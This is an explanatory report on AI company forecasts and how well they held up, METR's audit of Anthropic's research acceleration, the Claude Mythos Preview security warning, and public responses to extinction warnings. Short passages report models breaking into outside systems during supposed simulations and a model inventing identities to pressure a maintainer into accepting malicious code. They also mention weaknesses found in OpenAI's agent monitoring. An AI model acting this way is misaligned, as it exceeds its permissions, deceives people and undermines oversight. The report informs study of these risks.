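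In a 2024 essay quoted in Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), Clark compared the episode to financial trading, where someone can be right about the future but wrong about the timing. By then, anyone could train a model like GPT-2 for around $20. Clark's comparison is fair but also convenient, since anyone whose prediction hasn't come true can say it was merely early.

### Forecasts by company leaders

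Amodei made a much more precise forecast on 10 March 2025. He predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in "three to six months", and said that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code" (transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) reported the twelve-month forecast without the "might".

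The deadline for the first forecast was 10 September 2025. Amodei hadn't specified whose code he meant, and whether he was right depends on that. If he meant programming in general, the forecast was wrong. Even Kevin Scott of Microsoft, who is not an AI sceptic, expected AI to take up to five years to write 95% of all code.

Amodei later said that the forecast was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. Some start-ups had reached that level earlier. The same article reports that AI wrote at least 95% of the code at about a quarter of the start-ups in one 2025 group at the investor Y Combinator. Fortune (2026) also judged the forecast largely true of Anthropic, but gave its time frame as six to nine months, which made it look more accurate than it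 was.

The forecast was a little too high even for Anthropic. The company's own count for May 2026, 14 months after Amodei spoke, was "more than 80%", which could be close to 90% but isn't essentially all of the code. Anthropic should also have been one of the easiest places for the forecast to come true, since it builds the tool and its engineers are unusually keen to use it.

#### Half of entry-level office jobs

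Amodei also warned in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Unlike most forecasts of harm, this one has a deadline, but the deadline is not until 2030.

Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and reported no large effect on employment by October 2026. This counts only slightly against Amodei, partly because total employment is a poor test of his claim. If entry-level office jobs were 5% of all jobs and AI had eliminated a tenth of them, total employment would be down by 0.5%, which ordinary economic fluctuations could hide. A better test would compare how many young people employers hire for work that AI can do with how many they hire for work it can't.

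Amodei's forecast is even harder to check early because of how he expects the losses to happen. He said in March 2025 that AI would make programmers more productive as long as it still needed them for some parts of the job, and would replace them only once it could do those parts too. He later said that a company where Claude writes 90% of the code needs just as many software engineers, or more. So steady employment today fits his forecast about as well as it fits the view that the losses will never come.

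#### Nobel-level AI and new discoveries

In the same March 2025 talk, Amodei said that within two to four years AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields and do any remote work that people do. He was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident, and said that if progress stopped, people would laugh at him for ten years. This is the best of the forecasts to score because it has a probability as well as a date, though someone will have to decide what counts as matching a Nobel Prize winner. It falls due between March 2027 and March 2029. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that such AI was likely if the trend held for another year or two, which is still within his original window. His forecast has not been pushed back so far, whereas hyped technologies often stay two years away for decades.

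In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman wrote that AI agents able to do real cognitive work had arrived that year, that systems able to find new insights would probably arrive in 2026, and that robots able to do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. The first was more a description of the present than a forecast. The second has come true, at least in mathematics. In September 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems that each carry a $1 million reward. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. The third forecast is still open, and it is hard to score because robots were already doing real tasks in factories when Altman wrote.

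A less flattering tally comes from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that grades what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only the Olympiad gold medal had come true. It marked Amodei's 90% as missed, along with these three:

- Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
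- Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

Five forecasts are too few to support a percentage, and the most publicized predictions are likely to be the boldest. The website also gives no partial credit, so it scores Amodei's forecast, which roughly came true for some companies, the same as Musk's. But people who follow AI through headlines mostly hear the most publicized predictions, and the ones on this list were usually wrong.

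### Todd's scorecard

Todd has argued since March 2025 that there is a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and critics at the time accused him of believing the companies' hype. In October 2026 he compared forecasts by four groups with what had happened, and concluded that nearly everyone had expected too little progress.

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. Events they predicted would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

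| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
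| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI would solve an open mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium problems | AI researchers, in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel he forecast with, yet AI scored almost three times as high on FrontierMath as he expected, three months before the forecast's end date. He blames his underestimate partly on a mistake about scale. If a model's score doubles every few months, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, but people who see only a two-point gain at first expect later gains to be small too.

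Revenue is a useful additional measure because a company can't raise it just by training a model to do well on a test, as it can with a benchmark score. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers found very aggressive, projected that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion by September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. But hype can also raise revenue if businesses buy AI mainly because they fear being left behind.

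Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the breakthroughs in mathematics. He made the forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI companies, called it "pure fantasy".

#### How far to trust it

Todd's choice of questions favours his conclusion, because most are about benchmarks, mathematics and revenue, where AI has done best. On his questions about the wider economy, the cautious forecasters were right. He and most others expected no large effects on jobs or output by now, and there haven't been any. He does report his own failures, including giving AI a 7% chance of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems by the end of 2027, and forecasting revenue of $225 billion, which may turn out too high.

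The errors in the table also aren't independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. It did, so everyone who had expected it to fade was wrong about many things at once. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will look wise after such a period, just as someone who is always optimistic about shares looks wise after a boom.

The errors in other forecasts were less one-sided. Epoch AI analysed forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers. Their median forecast was nearly exact on FrontierMath (40%, against an actual 40.7%) and on a set of machine-learning problems. It was too low on a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%) and too high on a software test (88% against 81%). But the forecasters underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI, expecting $16 billion against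 an actual $30.4 billion.

Three quarters of these forecasters thought that human-level AI had more than a 10% chance of leading to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. If alarm about AI came from an inflated idea of what it can do, they should have badly overestimated its progress, but they didn't. They did greatly overestimate how many Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem.

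Todd's ranking of experts above superforecasters may depend on the questions too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that the two groups were almost equally accurate on short-run questions in the 2022 tournament. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that by spring 2026 both groups expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier.

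The comparison with sceptics matters more to the hype charge than the exact ranking. A leader who predicts six months for something that takes 18 is exaggerating, and an investor or a student choosing a career could lose a lot by believing it. But researchers with no product to sell were off by almost three decades on the mathematics question, so someone who dismissed the companies' forecasts and relied on those researchers would have been much further from the truth.

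Readers could therefore allow for delays in the leaders' forecasts rather than dismiss them. In October 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 29 months later. If that timeline slips in the same proportion as Todd's six-month forecasts, the system would arrive between March 2028 and January 2033. Todd's rule may not hold for longer forecasts, especially if a goal needs abilities that today's models lack.

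### Crying wolf

Warnings of catastrophe are much harder to score than forecasts of test results. Jones writes that AI leaders have warned for years of mass job losses, unimaginable risks and loss of control, and that "None of that has come to pass." He says he can no longer tell whether the latest warning reflects a real danger or a coming share sale. His main complaint is that false alarms damage trust, making it harder for the public to respond to AI's real dangers.

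In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) thinks AI is the latest subject of an old kind of alarm. He cites H.G. Wells, who wrote shortly after the Second World War that the end of everything we call life was "close at hand", and Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, who declared in 1979 that the world was heading for nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it.

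History justifies some suspicion of confident predictions of doom, but Mueller's list is weaker evidence than it looks. A correct forecast of human extinction would leave nobody to record it, so every such forecast that anyone can look back on has failed, whatever the true risk was. This doesn't apply to forecasts of disasters that people would survive, such as most wars, and some of Mueller's examples are of this kind. But one of them gives some reason to take warnings seriously. After the First World War, a British prime minister warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. Chemical weapons, the main fear at the time, played almost no part in the Second World War, but the war killed tens of millions of people.

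Mueller adds that today's alarmists have learned to protect themselves. If they give a 10% chance of extinction within a decade and everyone survives, they can claim to have been "90 percent right". He is correct that a safe decade would hardly test their forecast. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the true chance is 10%, as Hubinger's estimate implies, or 0.01%, which is close to LeCun's. After ten years without a catastrophe, the reader's confidence in the higher figure should fall only from 50% to 47%, a slight shift toward LeCun's estimate.

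#### Safe so far

The usual reply to the cry-wolf argument is that the companies warn of a risk that grows with AI's abilities, so they would expect the early years to be safe. If the chance of a disaster were 0.1% in the first year and doubled every year, the chance of one in the first five years would be about 3%. If none happened, the chance in the next five would be about 71%. Five years without a disaster would therefore be almost no reassurance if the risk grew this way.

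Early years without a disaster would not be evidence of the danger, since sceptics expect them too. The reply that the danger is still to come works only for people who said in advance that it would come later, not for someone who warned of disaster by 2025. OpenAI said in 2019 that the danger would come later, and Amodei told an interviewer in 2017 that he was installing a fire alarm.

If the danger is growing, models should become more capable of causing harm before they cause much of it. Epoch AI's forecasters gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025, and OpenAI did. This gives the warnings some support, but OpenAI was rating its own models, and the rating measures the harm somebody could do with them, not harm anyone has done.

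#### When people listen

A warning can fail to come true because people acted on it. If an engineer says that a bridge will collapse and the city repairs it, the bridge stays up, but the engineer wasn't wrong. Mueller cites a New York Times editorial arguing that people can restrain a dangerous innovation once they decide to. He means this as a reason for calm, but people may decide to restrain something only after somebody has alarmed them.

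This defence makes a warning untestable if the warning's author counts a disaster as proof of the danger and the absence of one as proof that people listened. To avoid this, the author has to say beforehand which precaution will prevent the harm and what they expect to happen where nobody takes it. For the bridge, an inspector could look for cracks in the old beams, or see what happens to a similar bridge that nobody repaired.

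GPT-2 offers a rough test of whether OpenAI's caution prevented misuse. By August 2019 OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, and only some of them had chosen a staged release. By November other developers had released larger models. If withholding GPT-2 had prevented harm, people should have started misusing these other models, but OpenAI had found no strong evidence that anyone had. Most likely, text generators weren't yet good enough to be worth misusing.

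The same problem will arise if the companies slow down as Amodei proposes and nothing terrible happens. He could say the slowdown worked, and his critics could say there was never any danger. It would help if Amodei named a measurable result now, such as how much less often models should exceed their permissions after a year of extra safety work. Researchers could then compare those companies' models with models from developers that hadn't slowed down.

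### Right about direction, perhaps wrong about speed

Williams takes a position between the believers and their critics. He describes a "superintelligence perspective" with three parts: AI will soon do most of the work of improving itself, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Each part makes a claim about the direction of change and another about its speed and scale.

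He is sceptical of the perspective, partly because it predicts the largest and fastest change in human history, and such claims need extraordinary evidence. But he argues that the best objections show only that self-improvement may be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the effects on the world more gradual. They don't show that the believers are wrong about the direction of change. He finds none of the objections decisive, so he thinks sceptics must accept that the believers may be entirely right, and that societies should take that possibility seriously in their decisions.

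Earlier forecasters were right that AI would keep getting better. That was fairly easy to predict, and it has been true every year since 2019. How well they predicted the speed depends on what one measures. In mathematics and programming, it was mostly the doubters who got the speed wrong. The doubters have been right so far about the wider economy, where output and employment look much as they would have expected.

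So Williams' doubts are most convincing about the third part, the rapid transformation of the world, and less so about how fast AI improves. Even on that transformation, the evidence is only a few years old. The believers expect the largest effects to come after AI can do most of its own development, which hasn't happened yet.

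## What have outsiders found when they checked the companies' claims?

Outsiders who have checked the companies' claims about pace and capability have mostly found some truth in them. In the most thorough check, METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Readers can't fully verify that conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

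### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any speed-up came from AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, and that they held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff. They also saw data on computing power, headcount and AI use, and benchmark scores for the company's unreleased models.

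The unreleased models affected the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could suggest one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The internal models make that hard to believe because they continue the faster trend. However, METR worked only from records and interviews, and neither tried the unreleased models itself nor asked to.

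METR's main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's summary that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023.

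The true uncertainty is larger than that interval, which covers only the error in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The choice of baseline matters too, because Anthropic's progress was fairly slow before late 2025. Suppose its score would normally rise by 10 points a year, but rose by only 8 during that period. A later rise of 16 points a year would be double the recent rate, but only 1.6 times the normal one. When METR included models from all developers, it found an acceleration of only 1.4 times. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'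 models.

Most of the METR team still estimated that the rate had doubled, partly because of evidence that isn't public. They said that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate wouldn't have surprised them. Their estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that a program or a language model can grade.

#### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have been moving at 1.2 times its old rate without AI, rather than 2 times. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said people now tried far more ideas, because AI could set up experiments that used to take a day or two. Another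 thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much AI would have to help researchers in order to double the overall pace. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. The calculation goes roughly like this:

1. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress.
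2. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, better algorithms must supply all of the extra progress. Their contribution rises from 0.5 to 1.5, so it triples.
3. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, tripling the output takes nine times as much labour.
4. The easiest discoveries go first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more labour still.

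Cotra allowed for a range of assumptions and arrived at about ten times. Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure in informal polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. But they voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on the weight given to labour in the third step. If that weight is 70% rather than 50%, tripling the output takes only about five times the labour.

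Other outsiders had used Anthropic's published figures to estimate the gain. Kwa (2026), also of METR, argued that merging eight times as much code implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, provided that each line was as good as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, called it very unlikely that Mythos Preview was as useful as making every employee four times as fast at everything. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's estimate is well above that, and its team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. The team's surprise makes the result somewhat more credible, because evaluators who already believe in a speed-up can easily find one.

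### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR could disclose that it had done so and say whether the findings depended on the removed information. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

The missing material includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving, forecasts for future models, and details of what might slow the company down. METR reported that it found no bottleneck in computing power or data holding back Anthropic's progress, but the analysis behind that finding is secret. Whether the speed-up will compound depends largely on the finding. Cotra warns that a simple extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year, and readers would need to see the bottleneck analysis to judge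 whether to take this seriously.

According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the cuts made it harder for others to check METR's work. He defended them by saying that the details had commercial value and that rivals could use them to speed up their own research. This is a reasonable argument for a company that wants AI to progress more slowly, but it would be equally useful to one that just wanted to protect its lead. The redactions are therefore weak evidence about which kind of company Anthropic is.

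Redactions don't have to be extensive. In February and March 2026, METR studied the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR could say in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. But facts about how a company trains its models are probably more useful to rivals than facts about how it supervises its agents.

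METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, so Anthropic couldn't change a finding, though it could hide the evidence for it. Anthropic had more influence over what METR saw, since it could refuse individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR hadn't yet reached any conclusion, so there is no sign that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. Still, the check would have been one of the better tests of whether Anthropic acts on its warnings.

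### The August report understated the speed-up

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and it concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

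Anthropic gave the public the less impressive description instead of rounding 1.97 up, less than three months before it filed publicly to sell shares. A company exaggerating its progress to impress investors would have rounded up, so this is evidence against the view that Anthropic inflates every figure it can.

However, Anthropic had a reason to stay below two. Its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Cotra describes as progress, plausibly caused by AI, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced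 that it had met the threshold, though it based this on the models it expected to build.

Anthropic's evidence was also thin in an earlier risk report. In February the company wrote that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and poorly framed, and had counted one missing answer as negative.

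Anthropic's formal risk reports have been calmer in tone than the essays of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer. A few weeks earlier, the company had told the public that its research was less than twice as fast. METR's assessment supports Amodei more on the size of the change than on its timing. METR dates the faster pace from October 2025, when AI probably wasn't yet the main cause.

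The result also applies to only one company. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October, so the whole industry may not have doubled its pace.

### Better experiments, unfinished work

Some outsiders test what the models can do without relying on a company's records. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Hong reported that none of the models met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 percentage points higher, although the two models score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index.

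The models did best on well-defined tasks, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. A report that is 82% right can still be useless to an employer if somebody has to redo the analysis to find the errors.

Epoch AI also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a reason to be careful with the internal figures that Anthropic produced by having copies of Claude judge Claude's work.

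A month earlier, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had published a much more favorable result in *TasteVal*. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same in every case, ran the experiments. Compared with the best attempt on each problem among 24 human experts, Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently, so it would need about 43 hours on a chip where the best expert needed 100.

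They also found that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If Opus 5.5 is typical of the trend, the best model at the start of that period was about a quarter as efficient as the best expert. In June, Anthropic had named this skill as Claude's main weakness.

The two results are compatible because a model could be excellent at choosing the next experiment and still write a poor report. TasteVal measures one part of a researcher's job, while Epoch AI graded finished work. In TasteVal, somebody else had already chosen the problem, and another agent handled the code. An employee at Epoch AI also has to notice that a result looks wrong, decide which of twenty findings matters, and write it up so that colleagues can rely on it.

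TasteVal also compares models with people, whereas Epoch AI asked whether the work was good enough to use. A model can do better than people and still produce work that isn't good enough. The tests also covered different models, but this probably explains less of the difference in results, since Claude Fable 5.2 was one of the strongest public models and still fell short.

TasteVal is probably more relevant than Epoch AI's trial to the companies' claim that AI is speeding up its own development. Researchers often have to wait for chips, so a model that gets more out of each experiment relieves a bottleneck that faster coding doesn't. Epoch AI's trial is better evidence about whether a company could leave the research to AI altogether, and it showed that in November a company could not.

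Epoch AI had earlier found one measure on which AI progress hadn't accelerated, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Companies haven't concentrated their training on this kind of problem, which may be why the recent speed-up doesn't appear in the results.

### The warning about Claude Mythos Preview

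Outsiders could check much of Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview within weeks. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company considered the model too risky for general release and gave access only to selected companies and maintainers of important software, so they could fix their systems before attackers got similar tools.

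At first, readers had little evidence for this beyond Anthropic's own statements. Anthropic described a few flaws in detail, but most of the others were still unrepaired, and publishing them would have helped attackers. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, pointed out that Anthropic gave no false-positive rate, meaning how often the model reports a flaw that isn't there. Without that rate, nobody could tell how much human checking lay behind the headline number, or whether the model was much better than existing tools.

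The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its own results within a week. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network from start to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. This confirmed that the model was unusually capable, but the simulation had no active defenders, so the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected target.

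Software maintainers had mixed experiences. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws the model found, compared with 22 from a previous exercise with Claude Opus 4.6. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received a report of five "confirmed" flaws. His team judged only one to be a real security problem, and a minor one. Stenberg thought AI tools were much better than older software at finding flaws, but concluded that the excitement about this model was mainly marketing.

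The same model could produce both experiences. Suppose it raises four false alarms in every project it examines. If it also finds 100 real flaws in a project, 96% of its reports there are correct, but if it finds only one, as it might in a project that experts have already searched thoroughly, 20% are correct. A single false-positive rate would have been less informative than Khlaaf's criticism implies. Rates for several kinds of software would have been very informative, and Anthropic was in the best position to publish them.

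Later events gave the warning more support. In July, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a weakness in HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. They had good reason to defend their work, so their withdrawal of it is much stronger evidence than anything Anthropic could say about its own model.

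Anthropic also disclosed four cases between July and September in which its models broke into outside computer systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. Bot Mutiny notes that in a separate test by the UK institute, a later model, Claude Mythos 5, invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The institute found no evidence that this caused real-world harm. These incidents show that such models can affect systems outside a laboratory, and that they can be dangerous even when no criminal is misusing them.

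Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview was therefore accurate, at least in its main point, about what the model could do. It is less certain that the limited release was necessary. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, attackers might have done great damage, or software makers might have fixed their products even faster. But the warning held up much better than OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, because outsiders almost immediately confirmed serious software flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

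### What can outsiders check, and who lets them in?

How far a reader can verify a company's claim depends on what kind of claim it is.

| Kind of claim | Example | What outsiders can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | A released model's score on a published test | The score, by running the test again | That the test resembles real work |
| Internal statistic | Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer | Whether it fits the company's other statements | The data, and the choice of what to publish |
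| Redacted audit | METR's estimate that progress has doubled | The published part of the reasoning | The removed evidence and METR's judgement |
| Forecast | OpenAI's automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Nothing much until the date | The forecaster's reasons |

Forecasts are the hardest of the companies' claims to check today, but they may become some of the easiest once their dates have passed. Anthropic's claim of an eightfold rise in code will be no easier to verify in 2028 than it is now, unless the company opens its records.

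Public benchmarks have the opposite weakness, because they cover only the models a company has chosen to release. For example, Kinniment and colleagues tested public models in November, when Anthropic's employees may already have been using better ones. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, notes that companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them. This delay matters more if AI is speeding up its own development, since each unreleased model may already be helping to build the next.

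The redacted audit can cover those models, but it depends on the company's permission. METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. It has worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on similar terms. Although METR doesn't rely on these companies for money, they can stop inviting it to do evaluations. METR itself noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

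Close contact creates other conflicts of interest. One member of the METR team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. The AI safety field is small, so evaluators will often know the people they evaluate and may later want to work for them.

So far METR has been willing to publish criticism of the companies that give it access. It said that Anthropic had understated its progress and hidden most of the best evidence. With Redwood Research, it also spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found some. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified the fixes. To do that, an evaluator needs to return, and a company can make this difficult because it controls access.

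More access wouldn't settle everything. CSET argues that better data on how companies automate their research would be valuable, but that experts might still draw opposite conclusions from it because they start from different assumptions about how AI research works. METR's team members, for example, saw the internal scores, the forecasts and the evidence that Anthropic later removed, and still didn't all agree on how much faster the company was moving.

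## How have the public, the press and governments responded?

Critics have argued since the companies' leaders signed the extinction statement in 2023 that even an accurate warning can do harm if it draws attention away from problems AI is already causing. In the best experiment on the question, headlines about extinction made people worry more about extinction, but not consistently less about present harms. There is much less evidence about how the warnings affect legislators, funders and editors.

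### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

The science journal Nature made the complaint in a 2023 editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reduce arguments of this kind to two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they ask to regulate themselves, turns public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
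2. If it does these things, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises. They found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment, and think it more likely that ChatGPT caused the boom, which then made people worry. They also note that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates about their industries without any talk of extinction. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophic risks. This is the opposite of what we would expect if talk of catastrophe drew lawmakers away from present problems.

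Against the second premise, they argue that attention isn't a fixed quantity, and that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while worry about extinction was rising. They accept there could be some trade-offs. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend money cleaning up its training data, which may do nothing to keep a very capable AI under control.

This is a good reply to the claim that present harms have dropped out of the debate, but it doesn't rule out that they get less attention than they otherwise would. For example, if a research fund doubled in size while the share it spent on present harms fell from a half to a third, spending on those harms would rise by a third. It would have doubled if the share had stayed the same. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause.

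#### Testing the argument on 10,800 people

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether the warnings distract ordinary readers from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in February, May and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. They assigned each person to one of four groups. One group read nothing, and each of the others read five headlines with short opening texts on a single topic: AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would be the same across topics.

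All participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would matter. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of whether AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, compared with reading nothing.

| Question about immediate harms | Change in the first test | Change in the June test |
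|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| How likely are they? (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| How much would they matter? (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

If the warnings distracted people, these numbers should be negative, but only one is. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look statistically significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so they applied a stricter standard. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed that standard, and the larger June experiment didn't repeat it, though the June result is still compatible with a fall of about 0.2 points. The experiments are therefore good evidence against a large distraction but only weak evidence against a small one.

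Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, even just after reading about the end of humanity. A few alarming headlines therefore probably wouldn't make most people forget about bias or job losses.

#### What about people with limited time and money?

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, says the experiments leave open how the warnings affect institutions' agendas, funding, choice of experts and regulation. According to the review, a reader can rate every danger as serious, but a legislative committee with time for ten hearings a year has to divide them among the dangers. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can obscure documented harms.

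*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that rich countries' focus on existential risk neglects harms in poorer ones, such as misinformation in Kenya. An experiment on American and British readers can't test that argument, because it concerns people in other countries.

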